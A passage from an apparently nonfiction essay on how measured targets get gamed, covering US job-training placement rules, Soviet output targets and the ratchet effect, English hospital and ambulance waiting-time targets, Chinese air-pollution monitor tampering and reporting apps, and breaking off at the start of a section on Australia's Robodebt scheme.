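Austin distinguished motivational measurement, which managers use to make people work harder, from informational measurement, which they use to schedule work or improve a process. The same figure can serve either purpose, and it becomes motivational as soon as managers use it to decide who gets a raise. Employees know this, so they have reason to adjust what they report even when managers collect figures only for information and nobody has mentioned rewards. Other writers had compared a manager to a pilot reading instruments. Austin replied that the comparison would be more accurate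 if gremlins, afraid that the pilot might replace them, controlled both the wing flaps and the readings.

### Job training and the ninety-day rule

Economists could examine these effects on a larger scale under the Job Training Partnership Act, which Congress passed in 1982. More than 620 local centers trained poor people for work and had wide discretion over whom to admit and what to teach. The Department of Labor assessed the centers by performance measures and modestly increased the budgets of those that did well.

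The program was meant to raise people's long-run earnings by teaching them skills. To measure its success, the department needed to know what each person would have earned without training. Researchers can estimate this by randomly assigning applicants to training or a control group, but one such study, at just 16 centers, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that the department's main measure was instead the proportion of trainees who had a job on the day the center formally closed their cases.

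As with Blau's placements, this credited a center with jobs that people would have found anyway. The department tried to correct for that by adjusting each center's standard for the local economy and the kinds of people it enrolled, but the correction seems to have been inadequate. Courty and Marschke report that research by James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith, among others, found that the measures, especially the early ones, correlated poorly with the real effect of training on earnings and employment. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith also concluded that creaming neither helped nor hurt the program's efficiency much. Creaming could still have been unfair to the people centers turned away, but the larger fault seems to have been that having a job on one particular day was weak evidence of a lasting gain.

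Centers could also influence which day that was. Under an earlier program, they had kept some trainees' cases open for two or three years after last seeing them, because an open case could not count as a failure. The department therefore told centers to close the case of anyone who had gone 90 days without training.

On average, the centers used the 90 days in whatever way most improved their figures. If a trainee had a job when training ended, they closed her case at once, before she could lose the job. Otherwise, they closed it as soon as she found work, or on the last permitted day if she found none. Courty and Marschke calculated that the centers' employment rates would have been 20 percent lower, on average, if they had reported results on the day training finished.

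What centers did at the end of the fiscal year is harder to defend than this practice, which arguably gave trainees a fair chance to find work. Each center still had some unemployed people on its books and could often choose which year to count them in. Suppose a center needed an employment rate of 64 percent and had closed 200 cases, with 130 of those people in work, for a rate of 65 percent. Closing ten more cases of unemployed trainees would have lowered the rate to 62 percent and lost the center its award. Centers in that position tended to hold such cases over to the next year. Centers that were well above their standard, or too far below it to catch up, tended to close them right away so that they would have fewer to count in the new year. The timing thus tended to depend on how close a center was to its target, which had nothing to do with the trainees' needs.

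The centers that did this most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke infer that staff diverted time and money from training to managing the caseload. That is plausible, but badly run centers might both train people poorly and rely more on timing to improve their figures, and comparing centers cannot easily rule that out.

In 1990 the department replaced these measures with ones that covered the three months after a case closed. It also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee, which officials thought had discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke later surveyed managers at some of the centers by telephone. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said case managers had begun tracking trainees throughout the three months. Some centers paid for childcare, transportation or clothes, and case managers pressed employers to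 keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said they offered no placement or counseling after the third month and did not contact the trainee again.

Some of this help was probably worth having, and the longer period left the centers less room to manipulate timing. But Courty and Marschke suspect that the centers may just have shifted their attention from one date to another three months later. They describe the history as trial and error, in which local managers discover through daily work how to influence a measure, and the distant officials who designed it find out afterward. The Department of Labor learned from what the centers were doing, but it did not replace measures it had introduced at the start of the program until 1990.

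## Soviet production targets and English hospital waiting times

The training centers risked only a modest award, but Soviet factory directors risked their bonuses and their posts, and under Stalin some risked prison. In the early 2000s, the heads of English public hospitals risked dismissal and public disgrace over a few performance figures. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the two systems and describes the English one as "targets and terror". It argues that such systems assume that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole and that few managers will game the figures. Neither assumption held in Soviet industry, and neither held fully in English hospitals, although patients there waited less and fewer of them died in emergency departments.

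### Tons, rubles and profits

Gosplan, the planning agency in Moscow, set output targets for the industrial ministries, which divided them among their factories. Planners could not specify every size of nail, so they set totals in tons, pieces, meters or rubles. A director earned a large bonus for meeting the total but usually got no bonus for reaching 99 percent of it.

Western economists first studied the results from a distance. David Granick's 1954 book on heavy industry in the 1930s drew on Soviet newspapers and journals, and Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. Alec Nove's 1958 article on "success indicators", the figures the state used to judge factories, collected complaints from the Soviet press. Such sources overrepresent grievances, but they agree that factories tended to make whatever most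 easily raised their output totals.

Soviet steel mills with targets set in tons rolled sheet thicker than their customers wanted. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could. Glassmakers made glass too thick under weight targets and so thin under area targets that it broke. The most famous example, a factory that fulfills its monthly plan with one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The cartoon is evidence that Soviet readers found such behavior believable, but not that any factory did this.

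Targets set in rubles removed the advantage of making heavy goods but rewarded the use of expensive materials. Gross output, the main measure in the 1950s, counted the full value of a product, including materials the factory had bought. If a clothing factory adds 20 rubles of work to each coat, a coat made from 30 rubles' worth of cloth counts as 50 rubles, and one made from 60 rubles' worth counts as 80. A director with a target of 80,000 rubles therefore needs 1,600 of the cheaper coats but only 1,000 of the more expensive ones. Using the expensive cloth lets him cut the sewing by more than a third, and shoppers get fewer coats at higher prices.

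The government knew about these problems and changed the indicator repeatedly. In 1959 it tied directors' bonuses mainly to cutting costs. Directors often found it easiest to do this by lowering quality, and they became more wary of new products, which cost more to make at first.

A 1965 reform replaced gross output targets with targets for sales and profit, so that unsold goods would no longer count. But customers facing constant shortages bought almost anything, and the sales figure still included the cost of materials. Profit depended on prices that officials set and seldom revised, so a factory did best by making whatever had a high price relative to its cost.

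In 1979 the government introduced normative net output, which credited a factory with a standard allowance for wages and profit on each product. Both coats would now count the same, whatever the cloth. But officials had to set an allowance for every product, and factories favored those with large allowances, usually products that took a lot of labor. A factory that found a way to save labor also risked a smaller allowance at the next revision. The economist Gertrude Schroeder called the sequence a treadmill of reforms.

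Mark Harrison later used Soviet archives to study accounting fraud from 1943 to 1962, and found that some factories also reported output that did not exist. Large frauds commonly involved conspiracies, and the authorities were often lenient. One reason, according to Bevan and Hood (drawing on Nove and Berliner), is that the officials who supervised a factory answered for the same totals as its director, so they had little interest in exposing him and sometimes encouraged him.

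Yet in its first decades the system achieved much of what its founders wanted, though people suffered terribly under it. Bevan and Hood credit it with industrializing a backward economy and rebuilding it after the Second World War. Tonnage was probably a better proxy early on, when the state mainly wanted more steel, than later, when factories and households needed thousands of different products in the right sizes.

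### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners usually set a factory's next target at or above its latest result. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 125 units a year and starts with a plan of 100. Its director gets 300 rubles for meeting the plan and 20 more for each unit above it. Planners raise the plan to match the factory's best result and never lower it. In the third year, late supplies limit the factory to 115 units. A candid director always produces as much as possible, while a cautious one raises output by five units a year.

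| Year | Candid: plan | Candid: output | Candid: bonus | Cautious: plan | Cautious: output | Cautious: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 | 800 | 100 | 105 | 400 |
| 2 | 125 | 125 | 300 | 105 | 110 | 400 |
| 3 | 125 | 115 | 0 | 110 | 115 | 400 |
| 4 | 125 | 125 | 300 | 115 | 120 | 400 |
| 5 | 125 | 125 | 300 | 120 | 125 | 400 |
| Total | | 615 | 1,700 | | 575 | 2,000 |

The candid director produces 40 more units and earns 300 rubles less. If supplies had arrived on time in the third year, both directors would have earned 2,000 rubles. Candor costs him money because it leaves no margin for bad years, which were common in Soviet factories. Nove observed that a wise director would fulfill 105 percent of the plan but never 125 percent. Berliner's émigrés described hiding spare capacity and hoarding materials as a kind of insurance.

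Planners could avoid the ratchet effect by setting the same target for every factory, regardless of its past results. But Bevan and Hood point out that this produces a threshold effect, in which factories already above the target can let their performance slip and results cluster around it. Reducing one effect tends to worsen the other.

### Why computers would not have repaired the indicators

Gosplan also had to calculate plans in which the steel one ministry promised matched the steel all the others needed, and do the same for thousands of other products. In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a nationwide computer network to collect economic data and help calculate plans. The government never built it in full, and ministries installed separate systems.

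A finished network might have made the plans consistent, but a ton of unwanted steel sheet would still have counted as a ton of output. The data would still have come from the same directors, so if the cautious director had reported a capacity of 105, the computer would have produced a consistent plan that left the other 20 units unused. Faster calculation might even have made the ratchet worse by letting planners raise targets every month instead of every year.

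### Star ratings

The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care that is mostly free to patients. Patients had faced long waits for decades, and in the early 1990s some waited more than two years for an operation. From 2001 the Department of Health rated each English hospital trust, an organization running one or more hospitals, from zero to three stars every year. It later also rated ambulance services and other trusts. The rating combined about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, mattered most.

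Trusts with three stars received more autonomy. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars in the first year the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. It also describes how nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

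Bevan and Hamblin thought that this damage to reputations was what made the ratings effective. They cite an experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues on hospitals in Wisconsin. A public report ranked 24 hospitals by quality, while a second group received their scores privately and a third received none. The hospitals with published scores made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though patients did not leave the low scorers. Managers acted because they feared for their hospital's reputation. But the English ratings also threatened chief executives' jobs, and Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge that nobody had separated the two effects.

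### Eight minutes for an ambulance

One key target required ambulance services to reach 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. Response time was a much better proxy than tons of steel. Researchers in Scotland had studied people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes. Only 6 percent survived to go home. The researchers estimated that 8 percent would have survived if help had arrived in eight minutes, and 10 percent if it had arrived in five.

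Three of the 32 English services met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without the ratings, but their services reached fewer than 60 percent of such calls in time. When the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed both.

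Some of the improvement reported in England was false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement plotted how many calls each ambulance service had answered at each response time. The numbers should have fallen gradually through the eight-minute limit, but at some services they spiked just before it and then dropped sharply. The inspectors fitted a line to the calls answered in the minute before the limit to predict the number in the minute after. In most of the suspicious cases, the actual number was far lower than chance could easily explain. At about a third of the services, staff had "corrected" times by hand. One service had spikes at every minute because its staff rounded their entries.

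The inspectors estimated that corrections improved a service's figure by at most 6 percent, whereas performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999, so most of the gain in recorded speed seems to have been real. The effect of the definition of category A is harder to estimate. Services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening and belonged in that category, and the share ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50. Staff at many services alleged that controllers chose or changed a call's category according to whether the ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

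Legitimate ways of meeting the target could also do harm. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients within eight minutes. Inspectors heard a common complaint that a crew arriving a second late was counted as a failure even if it saved the patient. Response times for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, hardly improved, as the multitask model would predict.

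The falsification continued after inspectors exposed it. They had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors later found that its control room had changed the times of nearly 600 category A responses between April 2005 and July 2006. Automatic clocks would have made this fraud harder, but someone would still have had to decide which calls were life-threatening.

### Ways around the hospital targets

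English hospitals had four hours to admit, transfer or discharge a patient who came to the emergency department. From December 2004, they had to meet this limit for 98 percent of patients. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004.

Bevan and Hood list several tactics that improved these figures. Hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the wait was measured from when patients entered the building. The ambulance crews could not answer other calls in the meantime. A separate target required staff to move emergency patients from a trolley to a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission, and one tactic was to put the trolley in a hallway and classify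 it as a bed.

Patients remembered longer waits than the hospitals reported. In 2004–05, 96 percent of patients were officially seen within four hours, but only 77 percent of those surveyed said they had been. People may misjudge how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large.

The worst harm came from a target for new patients at an eye clinic. The hospital met it by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and as a result 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the data behind the ratings, so they could not estimate how common gaming was. They suspected that ministers, like Soviet supervisors, preferred not to look for gaming.

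### England compared with Scotland

Ministers had also set a maximum wait for planned operations, which they lowered in stages from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Waits might have shortened anyway, so researchers needed to compare England with somewhere that had no such regime. A new Scottish administration had taken control of Scotland's health service from the UK government in 1999 and had chosen not to attach strong sanctions to its targets.

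Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones. This cancels out anything that shortened waits equally in both countries, such as a new surgical technique. The share of people on the list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data. On the more cautious estimates, this was a fall of about 20 percent from the 1997 level, compared with about 35 percent for waits of more than nine months and about 60 percent for waits of more than a year.

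The comparison was difficult because Scotland's published figures left out many patients, such as those who had postponed an operation or whom doctors considered low priority. In December 2002 these made up 28 percent of the nearly 109,000 people waiting. Propper and colleagues used two versions of the waiting list and a separate set of discharge records, and the English improvement appeared in all three. England was also spending more on health, but adjusting for spending or staff numbers reduced some of the estimates without eliminating the effect. The researchers could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions used to enforce them.

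Hospitals might have shortened waits by neglecting other work. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) looked for signs of this. The average wait fell by 13 days. English hospitals treated more planned patients, and the researchers found no drop in emergency care or in the quality of care they measured. They also found that hospitals suspended patients or removed them from the lists, which made the figures look better, but concluded that this did not harm patients' health.

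Later evidence on planned care is less reassuring. The maximum wait fell to 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics article *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Medical Xpress (2023) reports a study of this target, which found that hospitals close to the target probably tried to reach it, while those far below it did not. The study warned that trusts might be choosing patients by the target instead of by clinical need, though it did not examine hospitals' motives directly.

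### Deaths under the four-hour rule

Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the four-hour target using data from all 155 hospital trusts with emergency departments. They checked whether hospitals had put less effort into unmeasured work or made the measured figure look better than it was. Waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted.

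A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), did find that the four-hour target changed medical decisions, and that patients benefited anyway. It used records of 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before the four-hour mark. According to NBER's summary of the research, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the last ten minutes before the limit.

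The spike resembles the one in the ambulance records, but false entries do not seem to explain it. If staff had been inventing times, some final digits would probably have appeared too often. Gruber and colleagues checked for this pattern and estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1 percent of records. Patients were leaving the department just before the deadline. Many hospitals had installed software that changed the color of a patient's name on a screen as the limit approached, and some had hired people to monitor waiting times.

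No comparable records existed from before the target, and it applied to every English hospital, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They assumed that the target affected only stays of between three hours and six hours 40 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to all the shorter and longer stays.
2. The curve estimated how many patients would have left at each point if the four-hour limit had not existed. The excess before four hours matched the shortage after it, which gave the number of patients whom the target had moved forward.
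3. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving them forward would raise the death rate just before four hours even if the target changed nobody's treatment. The researchers calculated how large this effect should be.
4. They compared the result with the actual death rate and attributed the difference to the target.

The target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected. It also made doctors more likely to admit them to the hospital, by 4.6 percentage points, but these patients received little additional treatment there. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been a way to meet the target, which is gaming or close to it, and they raised the government's inpatient costs by about 5 percent. But the 30-day death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent, and the one-year rate fell by about 3 percent.

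Shorter waits are more likely than extra admissions to have saved these people. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to separate the two effects. For the most severe diagnoses, the target shortened waits more and prevented more deaths than it did for other patients, but it didn't produce more extra admissions. When hospital wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but the reduction in deaths stayed about the same.

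The study's weakest point is its assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried the healthier ones, the target would appear to save lives even if it did not. The researchers tested this with characteristics that the target could not change, such as age and arrival by ambulance, and found little sign of selection. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, so any resulting bias would make the estimated benefit too low. But the study measures only the effect of the deadline in hospitals that had already reorganized around it, so it cannot show what the whole policy achieved after 2000.

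### After the strong sanctions

The government abandoned star ratings after 2005 and relaxed the four-hour standard to 95 percent in November 2010, although fines for missing it continued for some years. England as a whole last met the 95 percent standard in July 2015. NHS England once planned to abolish the target. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reported that 72 percent of visits in England and 66.6 percent in Scotland met the standard during one October, apparently in 2024. NHS England asked hospitals to reach only 78 percent for March 2026.

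Waiting times still tracked patient safety. HealthExec, a trade news site, describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived. But a sanction can motivate managers only if they have some way to avoid it, and hospitals no longer had enough beds and staff to prevent long waits. The study of the 18-week target also found that the target's threshold effect disappeared during the pandemic, when most hospitals had almost no chance of meeting it.

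### Why the English targets did better

Patients suffer from waiting itself, so managers who cared only about their hospital's rating could still help them by treating them sooner. A factory that produced more tons, by contrast, might help nobody. This was the main advantage of the English targets, and it did not depend on managers being honest or well-intentioned.

The four-hour rule also left most medical decisions to doctors, though it affected whom they dealt with next. Gruber and colleagues found that doctors shifted their attention from some new arrivals to patients about to pass the limit. They found this shift only for new arrivals who were themselves likely to stay more than three hours. Hospitals' priorities between sicker and healthier patients were much the same in busy and quiet periods. Soviet directors had some discretion too, but they used much of it to choose products that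 suited the plan. Their customers could seldom refuse what they made, and shortages often made it easier to distort the figures than to meet the target honestly. English hospitals, by contrast, were receiving more money and staff during the years when their waits fell most.

Outsiders could check the English results against information that hospitals did not control, such as the national register of deaths, patient surveys and waiting times in Scotland. Bevan and Hood wanted more of these checks, including proper audits and unannounced visits. They also suggested keeping some details of the measurement uncertain, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on.

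England's strictest period lasted only about five years, compared with some sixty years of Soviet targets. Bevan and Hood feared that honest managers would gradually learn that gaming the targets is rewarded, and Wiltshire's repeated falsification supports them. But Gruber and colleagues found fewer deaths in records from 2011 to 2013, more than six years after the four-hour rule took effect. The rule was still saving lives after hospitals had had plenty of time to learn how to get around it.

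## Automatic pollution monitors and reporting apps in China

Like Soviet factory directors and English ambulance controllers, Chinese city governments reported the figures by which their superiors judged them, in this case for air pollution. From 2013 the central government replaced these reports with automatic monitors that send hourly readings directly to Beijing. It used the monitors to oversee local officials, who still decided which polluters to punish.

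Those officials had good reason to understate pollution. Higher authorities decide which mayors to promote, and for a long time they looked mainly at economic growth. Axbard and Deng (2020) explain in *Informed Enforcement* that, starting with the five-year plan that began in 2011, mayors also had to meet environmental targets to win promotion. In January 2014 the environment ministry signed agreements with all 31 provinces, each specifying how far particle pollution had to fall by 2017. Closing a steelworks would help a mayor meet the pollution target but hurt growth, whereas changing a figure in a report took little effort and did not hurt growth.

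The new monitors measured six pollutants, including PM10 and PM2.5 (particles up to 10 and 2.5 micrometers across). The government installed them in 74 major cities in 2013, another 87 in 2014 and the remaining 177 by the start of 2015. It published the readings online every hour.

### The jump in reported pollution

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much pollution officials had been hiding by comparing reported PM10 just before and just after 654 stations switched to automatic reporting. The stations switched on different days, and changes in weather or season would not be expected to worsen the air on the day each one was connected to Beijing. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. A station that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic meter would now report 135, so the old figure had left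 out about a quarter of the particles.

Satellite data offered a check because satellites estimate pollution from how particles in the air block light, and local officials can't alter the readings. If the air had become dirtier on those days, the satellite data should have jumped too. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis and found no such jump across the full sample. They found one in part of the sample when they used different weather data, but it was too small to matter. The main result also held in their other tests.

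*Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) found that the estimated change in readings was positive in more than 70 percent of the 123 cities, and too large to attribute to chance in 33 of them. The changes differed a good deal between cities, whereas new instruments that simply read higher than the old ones would tend to produce a similar jump everywhere. Understatement of pollution was therefore widespread, though the data can't show exactly which cities cheated.

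After the monitors were automated, online searches for face masks rose by 200 percent and searches for air filters by 28 percent. Greenstone and colleagues treat such searches as strong predictors of purchases, and they infer that people had been buying too little protection because false pollution figures had misled them.

### Inspectors gather around the monitors

Once officials could no longer write down a lower figure, they had to lower the monitors' readings some other way, such as by making nearby factories pollute less.

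Axbard and Deng studied the 177 cities that received their first monitors in 2015. They used 55,000 records of environmental enforcement to compare firms near a monitor with firms farther away. Before 2015, a firm's distance from the future monitor made no difference to its chance of punishment. Afterward, enforcement rose most within five kilometers of a monitor and less at 10 to 15 kilometers, with no detectable extra increase beyond that. Chinese newspapers reported that some cities had drawn special zones around their monitors and sent inspectors into those zones. Others recruited volunteers to check nearby restaurants for smoke.

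La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reproduced the 2024 journal version of the study. In that version, a monitor within 10 kilometers raised a firm's chance of punishment by 0.33 percentage points, an increase of about 70 percent relative to the average of 0.46 percent, although punishment remained rare.

Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model would predict both this shift toward the measured spot and neglect of officials' other work, but there is less sign of the neglect. Enforcement against water pollution and solid waste near the monitors did not change noticeably. The extra inspections had real consequences. Officials suspended production, ordered new equipment and issued fines more often, while mere warnings did not increase. They were strictest with the heaviest polluters. After the monitors arrived, they also began to act more in dry years, when there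 was less rain to clear the air.

Air near the monitors could have improved while factories elsewhere polluted more, so Axbard and Deng used satellite data for each city's whole territory, including the countryside. The ministry assigned monitors by a formula based on population and the size of the built-up area, which allowed them to compare cities just above a size cutoff with otherwise similar cities just below it. Those above had about 1.5 more monitors. Each additional monitor reduced pollution across the whole city by about 3 percent, and the median city had three monitors.

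The monitors supplied reliable information to an existing system of rewards, so they achieved this mainly where officials wanted promotion. City leaders must retire at 60 and are expected to serve at least three years in a post, so those older than 57 at the national congress of March 2018 had little to gain from good figures. In their cities, the effect of an extra monitor was 50 to 100 percent smaller.

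### Cotton, water trucks and contracts

Anyone who can reach the air intake of an automatic monitoring station can change its readings. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of a Chinese criminal judgment, describes how officials did this in the Chang'an district of Xi'an. A company from another city maintained the station, and the rules forbade anyone else to enter. When the station moved to a university roof in February 2016, Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, got hold of the key and memorized the password. He and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the samplers.

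They were under pressure from above. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports Li's testimony that the director of the district's environmental bureau had told them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". The cotton's effect on the readings was too obvious. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on March 5, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41 percent while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14 percent. Staff at the national monitoring center noticed during an audit. The court regarded the sampler as part of a computer system and sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting that system.

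Other methods were harder to punish. Water spray removes dust from the air around a sensor, and a city can say it was cleaning the street. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) covers a case in Xinyu, where a water truck driver lost his job but the officials in charge received only warnings and demerits. The environment ministry admitted that punishments for such interference were not effective.

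The ministry had already tried to remove the opportunity by taking the monitors away from city governments during 2016 and paying six private companies to run them. Axbard and Deng found that readings then followed the satellite data about 40 percent more closely. They also found that "background" monitors, which stand in scenic areas outside the cities and are not used to judge officials, had followed the satellite data more closely from the start and were less affected by the handover. The pattern fits Campbell's comparison of votes and census figures in Chicago. However, there were few background monitors, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

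The handover did not stop the tampering. Hou (2018) reports in the China Daily article *City told to correct problems of false air data* that people interfered with six stations in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. The head of the city's environmental bureau had asked a subordinate to find ways to "beautify" the data. According to the article, the bureau's recruits were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats and helmets to hide their faces. The courts convicted 16 people, including the bureau's head.

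Cities could also influence monitoring without leaving physical evidence such as cotton. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) examined how cities dealt with the six companies after the handover. The ministry assigned each company cities scattered across several provinces and paid it directly. But cities also bought equipment and services, for instance to monitor industrial zones, and they could buy these from the company that ran their official monitors.

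Many cities gave contracts to the company that operated their own pollution monitors. Before the reform, a city that dealt with one of the six monitoring companies at all had a 12.5 percent chance of giving it a contract in any quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company that operated the city's monitors than for the other five. The increase came from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, but satellite readings around the same stations showed no significant change.

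The evidence of collusion is indirect, since nobody observed a company altering a reading. Satellite estimates are also imprecise, so they might miss a real improvement of a few percent. But the change in penalties for air pollution does not fit a real improvement. After the contracts, cities punished distant firms more often, while penalties for firms within 15 kilometers of a monitor stayed flat or fell slightly, even though the nearby firms were on average larger and dirtier. Axbard and Deng found the reverse. While officials believed a monitor's readings were accurate, they put pressure on the factories around it, but once they had influence over its operator, they could leave those factories alone.

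### How much of the cleaner air was real

Some of the improvement in air quality was real. The 3 percent reduction per monitor was measured by satellite, so neither cotton in the monitors nor contracts with their operators can explain it. The false reporting that automation ended was also much larger than anything the later studies found. Officials who reported their own figures left out about a quarter of the PM10, whereas readings fell by at most 5 percent after a contract with the operator. The two figures measure different things, since the second covers only the change after a contract, but they suggest that cheating became harder and less rewarding.

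The official figures nevertheless made progress look better than it was. Fisman and colleagues plotted each city's worst reading for each month. Both the monitors and the satellites recorded a large drop around the end of 2015, when the ministry announced the handover. The monitors then showed the worst days improving further through 2018, but the satellites did not.

Fisman and colleagues also estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the benefit of monitoring in the more polluted cities that signed such contracts. That may be too high. They found that PM2.5 in those cities was 0.56 micrograms per cubic meter higher than it would otherwise have been, and divided this by a benefit of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, taken from Axbard and Deng. But in the 2020 version of their paper, Axbard and Deng gave a similar range, 0.41 to 0.64, as the benefit of each additional monitor. If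 the 0.42 to 0.86 range is also per monitor, a city with three monitors would have lost about 22 to 44 percent of the benefit, which is still a serious loss.

China has responded with more automation and heavier penalties. A national regulation on environmental monitoring, which took effect on January 1, 2026, emphasizes automated and "smart" monitoring (Xinhua, *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring*, 2025). CGTN (2026) reports that it allows fines and industry bans and punishes the individuals responsible as well as their organizations. The regulation also encourages remote sensing, and officials plan to expand the country's fleet of monitoring satellites by 2030. Because a satellite covers the whole city, an official could not improve its reading by cleaning up one neighborhood or wetting one street, as is possible with a rooftop station.

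### Formalism at the fingertips

The monitors worked as well as they did because they measured the air, which was what the government wanted to improve. But officials in Chinese townships and villages do much work that no instrument can measure, such as settling quarrels, checking on elderly people and persuading farmers not to burn straw. Their superiors cannot watch this work, so they ask for evidence, which smartphones have made very easy to demand. An official may have to log in to several apps a day, upload photographs of visits and meetings, acknowledge every notice in a chat group and collect points for all of this.

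Chinese authorities call this "formalism at the fingertips". The Communist Party uses "formalism" to mean the appearance of work without the substance. The apps encourage it because they record the appearance. Suppose a village official has six hours for home visits. Helping a household takes half an hour, and photographing the visit and filling in the form takes another 15 minutes, so she can complete eight visits. A colleague who only takes the photograph on the doorstep and fills in the form can record 24 visits, and so appear three times as productive on the app without helping anyone.

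The best-known points system is in Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app that the Party's publicity department launched in January 2019. Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos and answering quizzes about Party doctrine. Some workplaces set daily quotas and ranked their staff. Programmers soon published scripts that opened the articles and played the videos automatically. The app automatically awarded points for this activity, so users could earn them without learning anything.

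In a March 2019 notice on reducing the burden on local officials, Party leaders told superiors not to let screenshots and videos uploaded to chat groups or apps take the place of judging the actual work. The practice continued, and in December 2023 the Party's cyberspace commission issued rules on fingertip formalism, which it described as a digital mutation of the old formalism and one of the main burdens on local officials. The commission told departments to close or merge little-used apps, and it restricted compulsory check-ins, rankings by points and requirements to spend a set time online. In August 2024 the central Party and government offices included the management of government apps in broader rules on local officials' workload.

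The apps serve departments in the middle of the hierarchy, which may explain why three sets of rules were needed in under six years. A county department that has to show Beijing it has carried out a policy can forward 2,000 photographs, but finding out whether the policy had helped anyone would take weeks. If an accident happens later, the department can also use the photographs to prove that it had given its instructions. Like Crozier's clerks, these departments protect themselves, in their case by making their subordinates document everything.

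This makes the apps a clearer case of means-ends inversion than the monitors. Documentation began as a way to check officials' work and then took up time they could have spent doing it. But village officials are rarely ritualists in Merton's sense, because they usually know that the photographs help nobody and may resent them for that reason. The superiors who keep accepting uploads as results are the ones fixated on the proxy, so more devoted or better-trained village officials would not solve the problem.

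Stricter apps would not solve the problem either. They could check the location of each photograph or compare faces to catch people who reuse old pictures, much as the ministry detected the cotton in Xi'an by comparing neighboring stations. But the ministry was protecting a measurement of the air, while a stricter app would only provide better evidence that someone had stood on a doorstep. Deleting apps has a similar weakness if superiors count the deletions, because a county can close ten apps, report the closures and move all the old forms into another app.

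## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

China's monitors automated the measurement of pollution, while officials still decided whom to punish. Australia's federal government automated the decision itself. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services pursued current and former welfare recipients for benefits it believed it had overpaid, and from September 2016 a computer system did most of the work. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A federal judge, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (All sums are in Australian dollars.)

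### How averaging created debts

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The aim was to support people when they needed it, so someone who earned well in November and nothing in January could get help in January. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the department's benefits service. The tax office had only the totals employers reported, which covered the financial year or whatever period the employer had named.

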